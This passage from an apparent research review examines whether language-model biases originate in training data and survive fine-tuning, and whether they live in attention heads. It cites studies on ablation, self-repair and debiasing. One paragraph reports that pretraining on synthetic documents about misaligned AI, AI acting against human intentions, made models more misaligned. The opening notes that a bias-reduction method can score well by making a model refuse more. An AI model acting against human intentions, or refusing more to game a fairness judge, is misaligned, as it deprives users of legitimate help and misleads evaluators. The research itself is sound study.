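Alam also warns against using the same measure to select heads and to judge the result. If a judge treats every refusal as fair, a method can do well in both selection and evaluation by making the model refuse more often. Yang and colleagues recognised this problem in 2023 and tested their masked models with a second measure of bias, but most later studies didn't do the same. These checks need little computing power. Alam estimates the entire audit took less than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, using a free online service.

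## Whether bias from the training data lasts

The studies of bias heads examined finished models, so they can't show where a bias came from or whether further training would remove it. The idea that attention carries a lasting bias from the training data combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Changing the data tests whether the bias came from it. Intervening on attention tests whether the bias depends on where heads attend. Comparing a model before and after further training or attempts at repair tests whether the bias survives them.

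### Did the bias come from the data?

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how word counts in the training data affect the facts a model produces. They asked models to fill in sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and tested three simple strategies a model might use: repeating an exact sentence from its training data, choosing the answer that most often goes with the phrase "is the capital of", or choosing the one that most often shares a sentence with "Paris".

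Retraining large models on altered data would have cost too much, so the researchers relied on comparisons within the existing data. For the last strategy, they compared the answer that most often appears with a subject with the next most common one. They also used sentences with other meanings, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". A model that still answers "France" is probably ignoring the rest of the sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy adds to a model's chance of giving the matching answer.

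| Model | Exact sentence | Most common answer for the phrase | Most common answer for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 BERT-base models with different seeds (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |

In models with random weights, the effect for the subject was always within half a point of zero, so the large values in the last column come from training. The effect for the phrase reached 3.6 points in either direction in these models, which makes the smaller values in that column less certain. A simulated model that always answered correctly scored only 0.23 for the subject, so accurate knowledge can't explain the effect.

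These estimates are causal only if the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the predictions, which they acknowledge they can't test. For example, the country that appears most often with a city may also be a more common word overall, and the calculation doesn't adjust for that. The study concerns facts, not stereotypes, although a link between "nurse" and "she" could come from the same kind of count.

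RoBERTa is the exception in the last column. Elazar and colleagues trained this model themselves on the same text as BERT, but it relied much less on the subject and more on the phrase. They suggest that this is because RoBERTa, unlike BERT and ALBERT, was not given an extra training task about pairs of sentences.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which acts against human intentions, made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is much stronger evidence that the behaviour came from the data than a comparison of counts would be. But the results concern behaviour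 and don't show whether attention heads played a part.

Some biases have no matching pattern in the data. Examples are the repetition that small transformers produce early in training and the preference for early tokens that the causal mask can create. Finding a similar pattern in the data is therefore not enough to show where a bias came from. News articles, for example, often put the main point first, but a model trained on them might have favoured early tokens anyway.

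### What fine-tuning leaves in place

An early test suggested that biases from pretraining matter little after fine-tuning. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa to recognise 28 occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. They measured bias by comparing how often the model correctly classified people who use "she" and people who use "he".

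Before this training, the researchers added noise to the pretrained model's word vectors, removed the directions in those vectors associated with gender, or replaced all the model's weights with random ones. The final biases hardly changed. Across occupations, the biases of models without any pretraining correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. However strongly the researchers corrected the word vectors, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon who uses "he" as one who uses "she".

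The biographies predicted the bias much better than the pretrained model's bias did. In occupations where the share of people who use "she" was 10% higher, the ratio of the two success rates was 6.5% higher. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the correction did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Steed and colleagues got a different result on a second task, in which they trained RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Classifiers for this task often flag harmless comments that mention words like "gay", so they deleted every comment containing such words from the fine-tuning data. The correlation with the original pattern of bias then fell to 0.09 without pretraining but was still 0.93 with it, so the pretrained model must have learned these associations during pretraining.

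The two results are compatible if a model can learn the same association in either stage of training. Correcting the pretrained model then has little effect because the model relearns the bias from the biographies, and cleaning the comments has little effect because the model already has the bias from pretraining. The correction in the first task also changed only word vectors, so the association may have remained elsewhere in the network.

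Repairs that change more of the model may last longer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) proposes fine-tuning a model to reduce bias on one task, replacing its final classification layer, and then fine-tuning it on another task without further bias correction. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that this kind of intermediate step can reduce bias in later tasks.

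### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were each fine-tuned separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave 12 models.

They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gave a score from −1 to 1. Each model's 32 scores formed a vector, and the researchers checked whether models with the same pretraining or models with the same instruction data had closer vectors.

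The silhouette score in the table summarises how well the two groups of models separate. For each model, it is the average distance to the other group minus the average distance to its own group, divided by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
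|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random groups | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Pretraining mattered more than instruction data, but even the groups based on pretraining overlapped a lot. Models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For instruction data, the difference was 4%.

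Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and so might preserve more of the original model than full fine-tuning. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that others had fully fine-tuned, so LoRA is less likely to be the explanation.

The title's claim that pretraining "planted" the biases needs some qualification. One of the tests measured whether a model accepts valid arguments more readily when their conclusions are believable. Before instruction tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. Afterwards, the original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained model. Pretraining therefore influenced which bias appeared, but the bias was hardly visible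 until instruction tuning.

This experiment also can't show that the pretraining data caused the difference, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture too. Testing that would require pretraining the same model on different data, as Tice and colleagues did. They found that the effects of their added documents weakened during post-training but didn't disappear.

The results for cognitive biases are consistent with those for biographies. The biographies directly taught a link between gender and occupation, while general instruction data probably contain little that would teach or correct anchoring. A bias from pretraining seems more likely to last when later training provides little evidence about the same cue.

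### Old mechanisms beneath new behaviour

A model may stop showing a bias while keeping the mechanism behind it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in small transformers that count letters. In one experiment, a model learned almost exclusively to count the letter "a" in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding 1.

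It appears to have done so. The fine-tuned model performed well only on strings with this relationship. When the researchers fine-tuned with a small learning rate and then removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model became good at counting "a" again and worse at its new task. They call such a small addition to an existing mechanism a wrapper.

Another experiment examined attention in a model whose original weights were generated from a program, which made its attention pattern easy to read. Every position originally attended to the letter "a", and this didn't change when the model was fine-tuned to count "b" with a small learning rate. A larger learning rate changed the pattern, but only if the fine-tuning strings had no fixed relationship between the counts of "a" and "b". This simple example shows how fine-tuning can turn a correct attention pattern into a shortcut without changing the pattern.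 Attending to "a" is right for the original task, but in the new task "a" is only a cue that accompanies the answer.

In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small language models that write children's stories to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. One removal method left twists in only 12% of stories. After 30 steps of the reverse training, this rose to 56% or 44%, depending on the learning rate used for the removal, and after 300 steps it was 69% or 81%, respectively. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300.

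The faster recovery suggests that the model retained something useful from the earlier training. If social biases behave similarly, a model that passes a bias test after fine-tuning could become biased again after a little more training on different data. But these experiments used small models and narrow tasks, and in the counting example the old mechanism helped with the new task, so training would tend to preserve it. Fine-tuning on examples where the cue leads to wrong answers might change the mechanism more.

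### How later layers compensate

Someone could try to remove a bias by deleting the responsible attention head instead of retraining the model. One obstacle is that later parts of the network may respond to the deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and followed three steps for each layer they tested:

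1. They measured how much every layer's output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer.
2. They replaced the output of one attention layer with outputs recorded on other prompts, which removed most of its contribution.
3. They let the rest of the model run normally and measured every layer's contribution again.

In one example, removing the contribution of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some later MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, such changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly contributed 1 point would lower the final score by only about 0.3.

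The later layers changed what they did because an earlier output was missing. This differs from ordinary redundancy, in which several heads do the same work all along. The change happened without retraining, the next time the model processed the prompt.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation after removing single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the later layers restored almost nothing, and on others they overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

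Part of the compensation comes from the rescaling step before the final scores. This step divides the residual stream by a number *S*, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in an answer's score as

change = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × *L* + (*S*/*S*′) × Δ*D*,

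where *L* is the original score and Δ*D* is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5.

The logit difference is usually what matters for bias, and rescaling restores much less of it. If the biased answer leads by 2 points and the head accounts for 0.5 of them, the same formula gives a change of 0.04 − 0.51 = −0.47, so almost all of the head's effect on the choice disappears. Rescaling also can't change which answer has the higher score. Results about compensation for a single answer's score may therefore overstate how much of a bias would return.

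Other forms of compensation could restore a preference between two answers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the heads in GPT-2 small that complete a sentence with the right person's name. After removing three heads that copy the name to the output, the researchers attributed 39% of the compensation to two later heads that normally lower the name's score. These heads lowered the score less because there was less to suppress. Backup heads also compensated, through a different mechanism.

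Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

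This pattern develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%. So a later layer may already cancel some of what a bias head writes, and may cancel less if someone weakens the head. But GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, so the pattern can't explain the compensation in that model.

These findings make failed ablations hard to interpret. In Alam's audit, masking the selected bias heads didn't make answers fairer, but this alone doesn't prove that the heads played no role in the unfair answers. The bias may also never have depended on the removed parts. D'Souza found neurons in GPT-2 that were far more active for stereotypes than for the alternatives, some by a factor of tens of thousands, but zeroing them one at a time changed the likelihood of stereotypical text by 0.03% or less on average.

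Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing a head twice, once with all later components held fixed, much as in path patching, and once with them free to respond. If the bias falls only when the later components are held fixed, they are compensating for the missing head when free to respond. If the bias doesn't fall in either test, the head probably wasn't contributing much to it directly.

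### The same heads before and after repair

Few studies seem to have compared attention heads before and after a model's biases were reduced. *What Changed?* (2022) comes close, applying the method of Vig and colleagues to models with and without debiasing and fine-tuning. The most influential heads differed between models and were often in different layers, and attention to words associated with gender also changed. Fine-tuning alone made the models less sensitive to gender, even when it wasn't meant to reduce bias.

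This suggests that further training can change which heads matter, but a new ranking doesn't show what happened to the heads that mattered before. If several heads have nearly equal effects, small changes can reorder them. A head may also drop in the ranking because another became stronger.

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) retrained only selected parts of GPT-2. Fine-tuning a chosen set of late attention heads reduced stereotyping, while fine-tuning random heads did not. This supports the claim that attention contributes to the bias. But the average reduction was small, and retraining all of the last four attention layers worked best, so the chosen heads probably weren't the only ones involved.

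An experiment that tests all three claims together would need to follow the same heads from pretraining to repair:

1. Pretrain two copies of a model from the same starting weights, on data that differ only in one association, such as how often "nurse" occurs with "she".
2. Use patching to find the heads that carry this association in the biased copy, and keep the list fixed from then on.
3. Save the model at intervals during instruction tuning and debiasing. At each point, measure how much the heads attend to the cue, how much they directly affect the logit difference, and how biased the answers are.
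4. Train the repaired model briefly on a small amount of the old data, and check whether the bias returns faster than it develops in the other copy.

Running several random seeds and comparing the results with other heads from the same layers would show how much of the change is due to chance. The measurements in the third step would help distinguish outcomes that look alike in a behavioural test.

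| Heads' attention to the cue | Heads' direct effect | Model's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No longer biased | Other components now counteract the heads |
| Unchanged | Gone | No longer biased | The heads still find the cue but copy different information from it |
| Gone | Gone | No longer biased | Training removed the shortcut from these heads |
| Gone | Gone | Still biased | The bias reaches the answer by another route |

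Pretraining makes this expensive to test, but researchers could start more cheaply with the actor-name classifier. They already know that its cue comes from the fine-tuning data and that head 11.2 uses it. They could train the classifier further on reviews in which each actor appears equally often with both labels, then check whether head 11.2 still attends to the names and whether the old preference returns after a few misleading reviews.
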